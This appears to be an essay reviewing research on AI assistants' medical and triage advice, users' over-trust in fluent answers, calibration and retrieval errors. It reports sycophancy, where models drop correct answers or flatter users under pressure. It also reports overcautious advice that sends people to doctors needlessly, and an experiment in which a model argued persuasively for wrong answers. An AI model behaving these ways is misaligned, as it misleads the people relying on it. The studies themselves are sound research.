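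The researchers compared the assistant's list of five possible diagnoses with the diagnosis participants later reported receiving from a clinician. Accuracy was about 28 per cent higher on average in the four versions that interviewed participants. The list included the reported diagnosis 78 per cent of the time with the standard questions and 72 per cent with the model's own questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Every version used the same underlying model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, so the improvement came from the instructions alone.

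The assistant's lists were also more accurate than those of doctors who read the same conversations. The comparison is a little unfair to the doctors, who could not examine the patients or ask their own questions. Fewer than one participant in ten reported a diagnosis, and some of those diagnoses may have been wrong.

Breda and colleagues attribute the Oxford result largely to incomplete or mistaken information from participants. That explanation only partly fits the GPT-4o figures, because at least as many right answers were lost after the model had mentioned them as before. Breda and colleagues' own study measured whether the right diagnosis was on the assistant's list, not whether users recognised it or went to the right place for help. A list of five could make users more likely to miss the right diagnosis, because it gives them more wrong suggestions to choose from.

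An assistant can avoid much of that problem by helping people prepare to see a doctor and leaving the choice to the doctor. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), another Google study, compared two chatbots that used Gemini 2.5 Flash, an ordinary one and one that followed a plan. The second asked about the patient's situation, explained what was likely to happen at the appointment, and drew up questions for the doctor. In surveys afterwards, 74 per cent of people who used the planned version felt prepared, compared with 57 per cent of those who used the ordinary one. Doctors who did not know about the study's design rated 67 per cent of the planned sessions as comprehensive, compared with 51 per cent of the ordinary ones.

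Patients' ratings did not correlate significantly with doctors' ratings, so the people who felt well prepared were not reliably the ones doctors judged well prepared. Tan and colleagues had no comparison group without AI, so even the better version might be no improvement on a handwritten list of questions. Only about half of the 866 conversations led to a completed survey, and far fewer people answered a later survey about the appointment.

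### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its assistant for health questions, in January 2026. It developed the product alongside HealthBench, its own test of medical answers, which includes emergencies. Within weeks, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which tested how well the product judged how urgently somebody needs care. In clear emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was too slow 51.6 per cent of the time, typically seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours when the right answer was to go to an emergency department at once.

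The researchers wrote 30 medical situations in two forms. One gave only symptoms and history, and the other added test results or measurements. They then varied the patient's race and sex, the obstacles to getting care, and whether friends or family had played down the symptoms. This produced 16 versions of each of the 60 cases, and 960 answers. They asked for each answer as one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department).

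ChatGPT Health did best on cases of moderate urgency. It correctly assessed 93 per cent of cases that needed a doctor within weeks and 77 per cent of those that needed one within two days. For the mildest cases, 65 per cent of its answers unnecessarily advised seeing a doctor, though none advised going to an emergency department.

The headline figure of 51.6 per cent comes from only four of the 60 cases. These were the only unambiguous emergencies, and they covered just two conditions, a severe asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. The assistant made 33 errors in 64 answers, 28 on asthma and 5 on ketoacidosis. In an extra set of four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, it made no such error in 128 answers. It seems to have done worse with patients who did not yet look desperately ill but could soon become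 so. In one asthma case, it noted that raised carbon dioxide was an early sign of poor breathing, but discounted it because the patient could still speak in full sentences.

Reassurance from friends and family also affected the advice, but only in borderline cases, where doctors would have accepted either of two levels of care. The recommendation changed in 8 of 240 answers without the reassurance and in 32 of 240 with it. Thirty of those 32 answers were still at a level the doctors considered acceptable, so this experiment gives little evidence that reassurance often led to dangerous advice.

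The inconsistency of the suicide warnings is harder to excuse. When a 27-year-old described thoughts of taking a lot of pills, a banner with a crisis line appeared in all 16 answers to the version without test results, but in none of the 16 answers to the version with normal blood tests, even though those tests don't measure suicide risk. The banner appeared for only four of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts.

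### How the answer format changes the result

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, objected that people don't ask an assistant to reply with a letter from A to D. The prompt they criticized also told ChatGPT Health to use only the information in the message and to choose an answer even if it would normally ask a question first. In their first experiment, using their own cases, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care for an asthma attack in 4 of 25 attempts when it had to pick a letter, and in all 25 when it could answer in its own words. Gemini 3.1 Pro went from 0 of 25 to all 25. Two Claude models recommended emergency care every time in both formats.

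An early version of the paper concluded that natural conversation restores an assistant's performance. The researchers then tested six models on the basic versions of the original 60 cases and withdrew that general claim. A doctor had checked that the messages rewritten in a patient's style kept the original facts.

| Wording and form of answer | Acceptable advice, all 60 cases | Too slow, four emergency cases |
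|---|---|---|
| Original wording, letter | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording, free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style wording, free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style wording, letter | 84.4% | 20.8% |

The free-text answers look the most dangerous in large part because of how two AI judges converted them into letter ratings for urgency. The models typically told a patient with signs of ketoacidosis to check their blood sugar immediately, see someone the same day, and go to the emergency department if the reading was high or they couldn't take one. The judges scored only the main recommendation, so they marked this as a C, meaning care within 24 to 48 hours. Every free-text answer that counted as too slow received a C rather than anything lower. About 60 per cent of all free-text answers made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report.

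This is a good reason not to repeat the 51.6 per cent figure as the share of emergencies that assistants miss. The asthma results are less reassuring. When the case gave symptoms without measurements, most answers in every format recommended something less urgent than emergency care. Fraile Navarro and colleagues question whether emergency care was the only defensible answer in that case. The doctor who audited their results agreed, but that is one doctor against the three who set the original standard.

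They also did not test ChatGPT Health itself. They point out that, in the original data, its advice was too slow for only one of the four emergency cases when the basic version of each was used. Using only the basic versions makes ChatGPT Health look better, because it recommended the emergency department for just one of the 16 versions of the symptoms-only asthma case, the basic one.

Conditional advice may be medically sound and still not help the reader. Someone without a glucose meter has to notice that the last part of the sentence applies to her, and the Oxford participants often struggled to pick out the right part of an answer. *CARE-Bench* (2026) criticises long answers that mix home treatment, emergency warnings and further questions, because the reader may not know which to act on. It suggests that when a description is too vague, the assistant may do better to ask a few well-chosen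 questions and add a short safety warning.

Neither triage experiment let the patient reply. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) uses the term "preformulation gap" for the difference between a tidy test case and what a patient first types. Doctors wrote the paper's four test conversations, which open with vague, misspelled and harmless-sounding messages and reveal the danger gradually. Four conversations are too few to measure how often assistants fail, but they test whether a model asks the important question before it gives advice.

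### Too many visits to the doctor

Emergencies are rare among the medical questions people ask online, and with ordinary complaints assistants more often err towards caution. *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) tested 22 OpenAI models on 45 real requests for help from an online forum, with ten runs per model for each case. Two doctors had judged that 2 of the cases were emergencies, 30 needed a non-urgent doctor's visit and 13 needed only self-care.

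The best model, o1-mini, was right 74 per cent of the time. Accuracy did not improve overall with later releases. GPT-5.2 with reasoning, tested in January 2026, got 217 of 450 answers wrong, which made it right only 52 per cent of the time. In all but one of those errors, it recommended more urgent care than the patient needed. Nearly every model recognised both emergencies in every attempt, but two cases are too few to establish that the models are safe.

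As a baseline, advising everyone to see a doctor within the next week would have been right in 30 of the 45 cases, or 67 per cent. It would have missed both emergencies and sent 13 people to a doctor unnecessarily. Some of the assistants had lower overall accuracy than this, but a patient with a heart attack would have been much better off using one of them.

Better instructions helped a little. Kopka and Feufel (2026), in *Increasing Large Language Model Accuracy for Care-Seeking Advice*, instructed ten models to compare each case with typical ones they knew and to imagine carrying out the usual decision. This raised accuracy from 63 to 68 per cent, mostly because accuracy on self-care cases rose from 13 to 30 per cent. The models still advised seeing a doctor in most cases where the person could have stayed at home.

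The harm from unnecessary visits depends on the health system and on who pays. A patient with insurance may lose a morning, while someone who pays for each visit may lose a week's wages, and either takes an appointment that somebody else could have used. The Oxford participants underestimated urgency with or without an assistant, so cautious advice could also correct a common human error, a benefit that these tests don't measure. In that trial, GPT-4o users judged the cases slightly more urgent than the control group did, but the difference was not significant.

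### Audits of written answers

Other researchers have asked AI assistants medical questions and had experts grade the answers. The results vary widely, for much the same reasons that hallucination rates vary.

BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* describes an audit of five chatbots, tested in February 2025. Of 250 answers, 30 per cent were somewhat problematic and 20 per cent highly problematic, meaning they could plausibly lead a reader to an ineffective treatment or to harm. The researchers chose subjects that attract misinformation and wrote questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice, so the combined 50 per cent probably overstates how often most people get such answers. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, and worst on stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance, where much of what the public reads is written to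 sell something. Open-ended questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. The chatbots refused to answer only twice, and all the answers scored as difficult to read, at about university graduate level.

Chatbots make errors less often when they answer patients' own questions. In an audit, Draelos and colleagues put such questions to four chatbots. Between 22 per cent (Claude) and 43 per cent (Llama) of the answers were problematic, and between 5 and 13 per cent were unsafe, according to *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and DeepSeek-V3.2*, a study of information about the skin condition rosacea. *The risks of AI-generated health advice* (2026), an editorial in a medical journal, gives examples from an audit of the same four chatbots. One answer recommended water for infants, and another reassured a person with heartburn without asking about their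 medical history. Penn State reports that an audit led by its researchers found answers to everyday health questions to be nearly 76 per cent accurate.

More recent models have improved but still make dangerous errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three models' answers to patients' questions about breathing problems, and GPT-5.5's were the most acceptable and most consistent. All three models sometimes recommended care that was too slow, and their serious errors were concentrated in acute and high-risk cases.

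None of these audits measured harm, which depends partly on what people would have learned without the assistant. A parent who asks whether a baby can drink water might otherwise have found the right answer on a hospital's website or got the wrong one from a relative.

### Patients with real appointments

The largest experiment with real patients ran for a month at a public hospital in China. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Directional AI Advice*, followed more than 10,000 outpatient visits and randomly offered some patients a chatbot before they saw the doctor. The patients not offered it are a true comparison group, because they saw the same doctors in the same month with whatever other information they had.

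The chatbot attached warnings to 88 per cent of its mentions of antibiotics and 91 per cent of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine, but recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 95 per cent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to developers' fear of legal liability. A developer might be sued over a drug its assistant recommended, whereas the patient or the health system pays for an unnecessary test. Each piece of advice can be accurate even when the advice as a whole is lopsided, so an evaluation that marks answers one at a time would not detect the imbalance.

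Offering patients the chatbot lowered the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87 per cent, and raised the share that included a test by 2.7 points, from 23 per cent. Only 17 per cent of these patients used it. If the offer made no difference to the rest, the effect on users was about six times as large, a fall of 27 points in prescriptions (4.6 divided by 0.17) and a rise of 16 points in tests. The changes came mostly from doctors who described themselves as open to patients' views. Total spending stayed the same.

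It is uncertain whether patients were better off. Antibiotics are known to be overused, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, but some patients may have gone without a drug they needed. Slightly fewer of the patients with access to the chatbot came back within two weeks, but the difference was barely significant, and it could mean they had recovered or had gone elsewhere.

Doctors found patients with access to the chatbot easier to talk to, and thought they described their symptoms more clearly and understood their condition better. The patients were less satisfied, found the conversation less smooth and were less inclined to follow the doctor's advice, though the surveys were small and some of these estimates are imprecise. In the Oxford trial, people had to decide alone what to do with an assistant's suggestions. Here a doctor could use the clearer description and discard a bad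 idea, which may be why the chatbot made a measurable difference.

Smaller field studies provide weaker evidence. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons, although they corrected or added to as many as six. Google's parent company funded the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. Even with no safety stops among 98 patients, the true rate of safety stops could be as high as about 3 per cent.

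*Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* reviews earlier studies, including some of tools from the COVID-19 pandemic. The tools recommended care that was too slow in 2 to 17 per cent of assessments, but no study attributed serious harm to a tool. In one study, 53 per cent of the patients whom a tool classed as emergencies did not visit an emergency department within 48 hours. Some may have found care elsewhere or not needed it, but others may have ignored correct advice.

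Nearly all the patients in the recent field studies already had a doctor to see or were preparing to see one. An assistant could help more in a district with no doctor within a day's travel, but the advice assistants give most readily, to see a doctor and have a test, is least useful there. A patient there needs to know what she can safely treat at home and which symptoms justify the journey, and the ChatGPT models made most of their mistakes on self-care.

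## Why people trust fluent answers too much

In people, fluency is some evidence of competence because it is hard to fake for long. Somebody who can talk easily about heart valves for ten minutes, in the right words and without contradicting herself, has probably spent years around people who treat them, and in that time learned which statements about them are true. Some people can bluff, which is why Goldman thought smooth replies were weak evidence, but most people who don't know a topic hesitate, become vague or change the subject.

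A language model learns to write well from all its training text, but it learns a particular fact only from the pages that mention it. So it writes as well about an obscure tenancy rule as about the capital of France, even when it gets the rule wrong. Readers who judge the model as they would judge a person will take good writing as a sign of knowledge.

### Calibration for the model and for the listener

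A speaker is calibrated if her confidence matches how often she is right. For example, 70 per cent of the answers she gives with 70 per cent confidence are correct. The probabilities a model gives to possible answers are a similar measure of confidence, but assistants rarely display them, so users have to judge from the words alone how likely an answer is to be right.

To catch an assistant's mistakes, a listener needs discrimination, which means being more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Good calibration alone doesn't help with this. If an assistant is right 80 per cent of the time, a listener who is 80 per cent confident in every answer is perfectly calibrated but can't tell which fifth of the answers is wrong. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUC, which is the chance that the listener was more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a randomly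 chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured both kinds of confidence. Each of 301 people in the United States read 40 exam or trivia questions with a model's answers, and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers calculated the models' own confidence from their probabilities. With the models' ordinary explanations, the AUCs were:

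| Model | Model's own confidence | Listeners' confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.78 | 0.59 |

The models' probabilities thus indicated which answers were likely to be wrong, but people received little of that information. People also overestimated the accuracy of the exam answers. With GPT-3.5, their confidence differed from its accuracy by about 29 percentage points on average, and those who thought they knew the subject did no better. The study's design explains some of this overconfidence, but not why people could barely tell right answers from wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure, so the models were right only 50 to 63 per cent of the time, and people used to better answers would naturally expect more.

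In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones were about 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest replies gave only an answer and a statement of confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting errors. The AUC, which measures how well people told right answers from wrong ones, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the replies that gave no reasons.

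The experiment also varied whether an explanation began with "I am sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure". When the researchers looked only at cases where this wording happened to match the model's real confidence, participants judged more accurately how likely the model was to be right, and were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Yet their own answers to the exam questions did not improve, because a person who suspects that an answer is wrong still needs a better one. When participants overruled the model, they were right 33 per cent of the time, while the model was right on 39 per cent of the same questions. An accurate "I'm not sure" about the eviction deadline would therefore help the tenant mainly if she had someone else to ask.

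### Medical answers that doctors doubted

For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions from a website where doctors reply to patients, and had GPT-3, a much older model, answer them too. Four doctors' ratings put 56 per cent of the model's answers in a high-accuracy group and the other 44 per cent in a low-accuracy group. Nearly 100 lay people then each read ten answers without knowing their source.

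| Lay readers' judgement | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

Readers trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. Another group guessed whether a doctor or a machine had written each answer, and was right about half the time.

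The result is less damning than the paper's title suggests. The doctors' answers were short forum replies, some garbled, and readers found them harder to understand than the machine's. An answer could count as "low accuracy" even if, when asked whether it was accurate, three of the four doctors said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". At least three of the four also knew that a machine had written the answers. Six other doctors who didn't know the source rated the machine's answers as highly as the doctors' answers. So some of the answers that readers seemed wrong to trust may have been acceptable. Even so, readers called 87 per cent of the low-accuracy answers valid, so they saw little of the difference the doctors saw.

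### Search when the model is wrong

In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to choose between pairs of cars for a delivery business, using either a tool built on GPT-3.5 or ordinary web search. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. On four easy comparisons, the LLM users took about half as long as the search users and chose correctly 95 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the search users.

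The fifth comparison included a Toyota whose cargo space the model tended to report with the back seats up instead of folded down. Only 47 per cent of the LLM users chose the right car, compared with 93 per cent of the search users. Of the 51 LLM users, 27 received the wrong figure. All 27 chose the wrong car, and none of them questioned the figure. Even so, the two groups rated their results as equally reliable.

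The researchers chose the Toyota because the model got it wrong, so 47 per cent is not a typical success rate. If we take the figures at face value, ordinary search leads to better choices than the LLM once questions the model gets wrong make up more than about 6 per cent of the total. The real threshold may be lower, because the LLM's three-point advantage on the easy questions could be due to chance.

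In a second experiment with 120 people, the tool coloured a measurement red when the model gave it a probability of 50 per cent or less. On the hard question, accuracy rose from 26 per cent without colours to 53 per cent with red alone, and to 58 per cent when the tool also marked high-probability figures in green. The colours worked mainly by prompting people to ask again. But Spatharioti and colleagues had set up the tool so that the error usually appeared in red and a second query could draw on the correct figures. In ordinary use, a model can give a wrong answer a high probability, and may repeat the mistake when someone asks again.

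Confidence labels did much less in a larger experiment. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of one answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Half saw a wrong answer, such as a starting dose five times too high. On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the accuracy of right answers at 3.78 and wrong ones at 3.63 on average. Among those who saw a confidence label or similar cue, the average rating was 3.77 when the cue signalled high confidence and 3.62 when it signalled low confidence. Signalling low rather than high confidence therefore lowered the rating by only about 0.15 points, as did an error in the answer.

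Differences between the two designs probably explain the gap. The red highlighting pointed to a particular number that the user could act on. The labels in the larger experiment covered a whole answer, and participants could only rate it. People also interpret confidence figures differently. In interviews by Warren and colleagues, some people took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was right. One thought high confidence meant that the system had already checked its work, so she wouldn't need to. A label could make over-reliance worse for a reader like her.

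### Learning from an assistant's mistakes

People trust an assistant less when they find out that it was wrong. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, learning that the answer was false lowered participants' trust by 1.4 points on the five-point scale. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested whether people can learn to trust an assistant less without being told that it is wrong.

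In the first experiment, 123 students answered two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and did no better than guessing. They then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, which was instructed to argue for a particular answer as persuasively as it could. In the first four conversations, it always argued for the right answer with some students and always for the wrong answer with others. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student.

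When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95 per cent of those with the accurate assistant adopted its fifth answer, compared with 61 per cent of those with the inaccurate one. In a second experiment without this feedback, students adopted the fifth answer almost as often from an assistant that had given four wrong answers in a row (89 per cent) as from the accurate one (90 per cent).

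In those experiments, students felt unsure about the fifth question. A third experiment, with 420 students, ended with a question that each student had answered correctly with about 95 per cent confidence. When students received feedback, an assistant that had always been right persuaded 67 per cent of them to abandon the right answer, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21 per cent. Without feedback, the figures were 38 per cent for the assistant that had been right and 48 per cent for the one that had been wrong, a difference that could be due to chance.

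Jones and colleagues found that trust in the assistant was high from the first conversation and fell only when people had proof of errors. They had expected people to start out wary and become more trusting as the assistant proved reliable. In a fourth experiment, people's final answers matched the adviser's after 83 per cent of conversations with GPT-5 and 65 per cent of those with a human adviser. The human advisers were other participants, who knew little about the questions and wrote messages a quarter as long as GPT-5's, so the result doesn't show that people would believe an assistant over a doctor.

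Ordinary assistants also aren't told to defend false answers, so these rates are probably higher than in normal use. And the students could resist somewhat when they knew something. In the first conversation, about a question they felt sure of, an assistant that disagreed with them changed their minds 84 per cent of the time when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. The condition without feedback is still the more realistic one, because the tenant will find out whether the assistant gave her the right deadline only once, in court, when it is too late to help her.

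### People who trust too little

A listener who can't tell right answers from wrong ones will also reject some that are right. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked 125 high school graduates to judge a model's answers to hard problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Half the answers were wrong, and participants earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Different groups saw different material alongside the answer.

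| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| Summary of the model's reasoning | 65% | 52% |
| Full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| Argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

People who saw only the answer rejected 39 per cent of the right answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning texts and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them. Their figures for the full reasoning text look better than this conclusion suggests, because it raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about 2. With 25 people in each group, though, that difference may be due to chance. Showing people arguments both for and against the answer is the most promising approach, because those who saw both accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones.

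Experts can also trust AI too little. The doctors in Shekar and colleagues' study who knew that a machine had written an answer rated it lower, and the radiologists in the experiment that Autor cites often overrode confident AI predictions. In the focus groups reported in *From keywords to semantics* (Halstead, Green and colleagues, 2025), 27 people who work with research data expected LLMs to speed up their searches but were reluctant to rely on them without more transparency.

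However, being suspicious of AI in general doesn't help people much when they judge a particular answer. In a survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, 81 per cent had noticed at least one false or inaccurate answer in the past month, and they rated AI answers only 3.1 out of 5 for trustworthiness. But similar people in the experiment hardly noticed a fivefold error in a drug dose.

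### When the assistant agrees with the user

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them even when this makes its answers less accurate. An answer that agrees only because of how the user phrased the question may sound like a second opinion, but it adds no evidence, like the repeated rumour in Goldman's example. If the tenant writes that she has probably missed her deadline already, a sycophantic assistant may wrongly confirm it, and she could lose her case as a result.

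Researchers often test for sycophancy by telling a model that its answer is wrong. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) calls a change from a right answer to a wrong one regressive sycophancy, and a change from wrong to right progressive. The regressive kind is hard for users to detect because, as *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) points out, someone who doubts a correct answer is the person least likely to notice that the model was wrong to retract it.

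Current models differ widely in how readily they change an answer when a user disagrees. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026) tested eleven models on 240 short moral cases. After a model gave its verdict, the user added a line disagreeing with it, and the researchers compared the model's next verdict with one given without that line. With the line added, GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 percentage points more often if the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and 5 points more often if the user only expressed doubt. Claude Haiku 4.5 reacted more to doubt (22 points) than to the opposite opinion (13 points), and Claude Opus 5's rate hardly changed in either case.

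A single sycophancy score would hide these differences, and would also hide that models gave way nearly 40 points more often when they were unsure to begin with. A user's mistaken view is most likely to prevail in those cases. Moral cases have no agreed answer, so Huang and Zhang also tested the models on arithmetic. One model reworked the sum under pressure and corrected itself, while another abandoned right answers without showing any new working.

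It is unclear whether sycophancy is declining. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports that recent models scored zero on nearly all parts of an older sycophancy test. But in a sample of only ten prompts from a newer test, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted the user's framing of a personal conflict half the time. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) found almost the same severity in Gemini 2.0 Flash and the much more capable Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, at 1.43 and 1.42 on its scale. A single direct instruction to the models cut the average score from 2.21 to 1.16, so developers could reduce sycophancy with little effort.

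AI developers may not want to make their models less flattering if users like the flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that people trusted a validating model more and were more willing to use it again. Flattery was also the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

The effect on decisions seems smaller than many people fear. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people a selection of 30 tasks, such as dividing money with a stranger or forecasting the stock market. Participants stated which way they were leaning, then either talked to an AI or decided without one. The AI gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Even so, it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations,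 whereas most of the 249 experts surveyed had expected it to push them further apart. It also slightly improved accuracy on tasks with a correct answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and allow for it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments in the reply. People who rarely used AI moved less from their original leaning, which supports this explanation. When the researchers made the AI more sycophantic, the benefit faded, and people's choices were no longer significantly closer together than without AI. Users also found this version less useful and less enjoyable. That doesn't necessarily contradict the 2025 finding, because people may like the current amount of agreement without wanting more. The ordinary version was about average in sycophancy compared with 102 other models, and newer models were no more sycophantic than older ones.

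### What accepting every answer costs

A simple model shows when over-reliance does the most harm. Suppose an assistant is right with probability *a*, and a user who has to decide alone is right half the time. One user accepts every answer, so she is right with probability *a*. A more careful user accepts 95 per cent of right answers and half of wrong ones, and relies on her own judgement for the rest. Her chance of being right is:

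0.95*a* + (0.05*a* × 0.5) + (1 − *a*) × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 + 0.725*a*

The first term covers the right answers she accepts, the second the right answers she rejects but reaches on her own, and the third the wrong answers she rejects and replaces with right ones.

| Assistant's accuracy | Accepts everything | Careful user |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 96.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 90.3% |
| 60% | 60% | 68.5% |
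| 40% | 40% | 54% |

When an assistant is very accurate, a cautious user does slightly worse than one who accepts every answer, because she sometimes rejects a right one. The two do equally well when the assistant is right about 91 per cent of the time. Below that, the user who accepts everything falls further behind as the assistant's accuracy drops. Over-reliance therefore does the most harm where the assistant is least accurate, such as on rare facts and local rules. Somebody who learned to trust an assistant on simple questions can easily keep trusting it on hard ones.

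The calculation assumes that the careful user's own judgement is right half the time, whether or not the assistant was right. But questions that a model gets wrong are often hard for people too. If she were right only a quarter of the time after rejecting a wrong answer, her accuracy with the assistant that is right 60 per cent of the time would be 63.5 per cent. She would still do better than if she accepted every answer, but by much less.

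She is also unusually good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Her AUC would be 0.725, close to that of the models' own confidence in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment and far above the 0.59 or 0.60 that listeners achieved. If she accepted answers at the same rates as Palod and colleagues' participants who saw only the answer, she would score 58 per cent with the assistant that is right 60 per cent of the time, which is worse than accepting everything. At the rates of participants who saw arguments for and against the answer, she would score 61 per cent. Advising people to be sceptical is therefore not enough unless they also have some way to tell which answers to doubt.

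### Whether trust in an unchecked source can be justified

*Chatbot Epistemology* (Schneider, 2024) applies two philosophical standards to beliefs that come from chatbots. Under reliabilism, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that reliably produces true beliefs, even if the believer can't explain the process. People can trust their eyesight, for example, without knowing how it works. Under internalism, the believer needs reasons that she is aware of. She would need to know how the chatbot generated its answer, what the answer was based on, that nobody had tampered with the system, and how to trace a mistake. If she didn't know these things, she would at least need confidence in experts who did. Schneider concludes that the chatbots of 2024 met neither standard.

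Her verdict on reliability is too general. She allows that reliability may differ between systems, but the tests on rivers and disasters showed that it also differs between subjects within one system. The internalist standard would be too strict if it required every patient to understand how a doctor reached a diagnosis. Patients are justified in trusting doctors because other people can check doctors and have reasons to do so. Examiners test them, colleagues see their mistakes, licensing boards can stop them practising, and courts can make them pay for negligence. Patients seldom see a doctor's track record, but they have grounds to think that a very bad record would have had consequences.

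Assistants have only part of this support. Independent testers publish accuracy scores for them, but the scores cover broad subjects and may describe a model that its developer replaces within months. People can sue developers, though the threat of a lawsuit may mainly lead developers to add disclaimers, as the drug warnings in the Chinese hospital study suggest. A doctor may learn that a treatment failed when the patient returns, but an assistant usually receives no information about the outcome.

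Trust in an assistant can still be justified for a kind of question on which somebody has measured its accuracy and found it high enough for the stakes. A question about the side effects of a common medicine may meet that condition. The tenant's question about her deadline probably doesn't, because no published test covers her local court. If she has nobody else to ask, she may still have good reason to act on the answer without firmly believing it. She could file her reply this week instead of waiting until the date the assistant gave her. She loses very little if that date was right, and she may still meet the true deadline if it was earlier.

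## Checking an answer: sources, links and court filings

The tenant could check the deadline instead of filing early as a precaution. Most assistants can now search the web and link to their sources, so she can read them herself. Opening a link is a good way to find out whether a source exists, but judging whether it supports the answer takes more time and knowledge, and many people turn to an assistant because they lack one or the other.

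### How retrieval works and where it fails

When an assistant searches the web before it answers, retrieval usually takes four steps:

1. The assistant turns the question into one or more search queries.
2. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and software picks passages from the top few.
3. The model reads the question and the passages together and writes an answer.
4. The assistant attaches links to particular sentences.

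Each step can go wrong. If the tenant doesn't say where she lives, the search may return a page about another state. The page may be out of date, or a landlords' association may have written it. The model may also misstate a correct page, for instance by counting fourteen days from when she opened the notice instead of from the date printed on it. The link may lead to a page about eviction that doesn't mention deadlines. In *Large Language Models as Search Engines*, Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues (2025) add that an assistant may cite a page that only repeats the original source, attribute an invented claim to a real source, or make up the source.

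Whether a link is good or bad doesn't settle whether the claim is true. For example, the planted papers on bixonimania fully supported the false claims assistants made about it.

### How far search lowers error

Search helps most when a question has one short, published answer. OpenAI reported in March 2025 that a version of GPT-4o built for web search answered 90 per cent of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 38 per cent for GPT-4o without search. This is close to the best case for search, because SimpleQA includes only questions whose answers had already been found on the web. In the Oxford medical trial, one of the three models could search the web, but its users still named fewer relevant conditions than the control group.

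News is harder, because facts change and sources disagree. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC organised a test by 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries. Journalists marked answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to news questions in 14 languages. The EBU reported that 31 per cent of the answers had serious sourcing problems, meaning missing, misleading or wrong attributions. It also found major accuracy problems in 20 per cent of the answers and at least one significant problem of some kind in 45 per cent.

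The 31 per cent figure describes none of the four assistants well. Gemini had a significant sourcing problem in 72 per cent of its answers, while the EBU reports a rate below 25 per cent for each of the others. If each assistant supplied a quarter of the answers, the other three averaged about 17 per cent. Broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since assistants use their reporting and may take their audience. A missing credit matters more to them than to a reader who got a correct fact.

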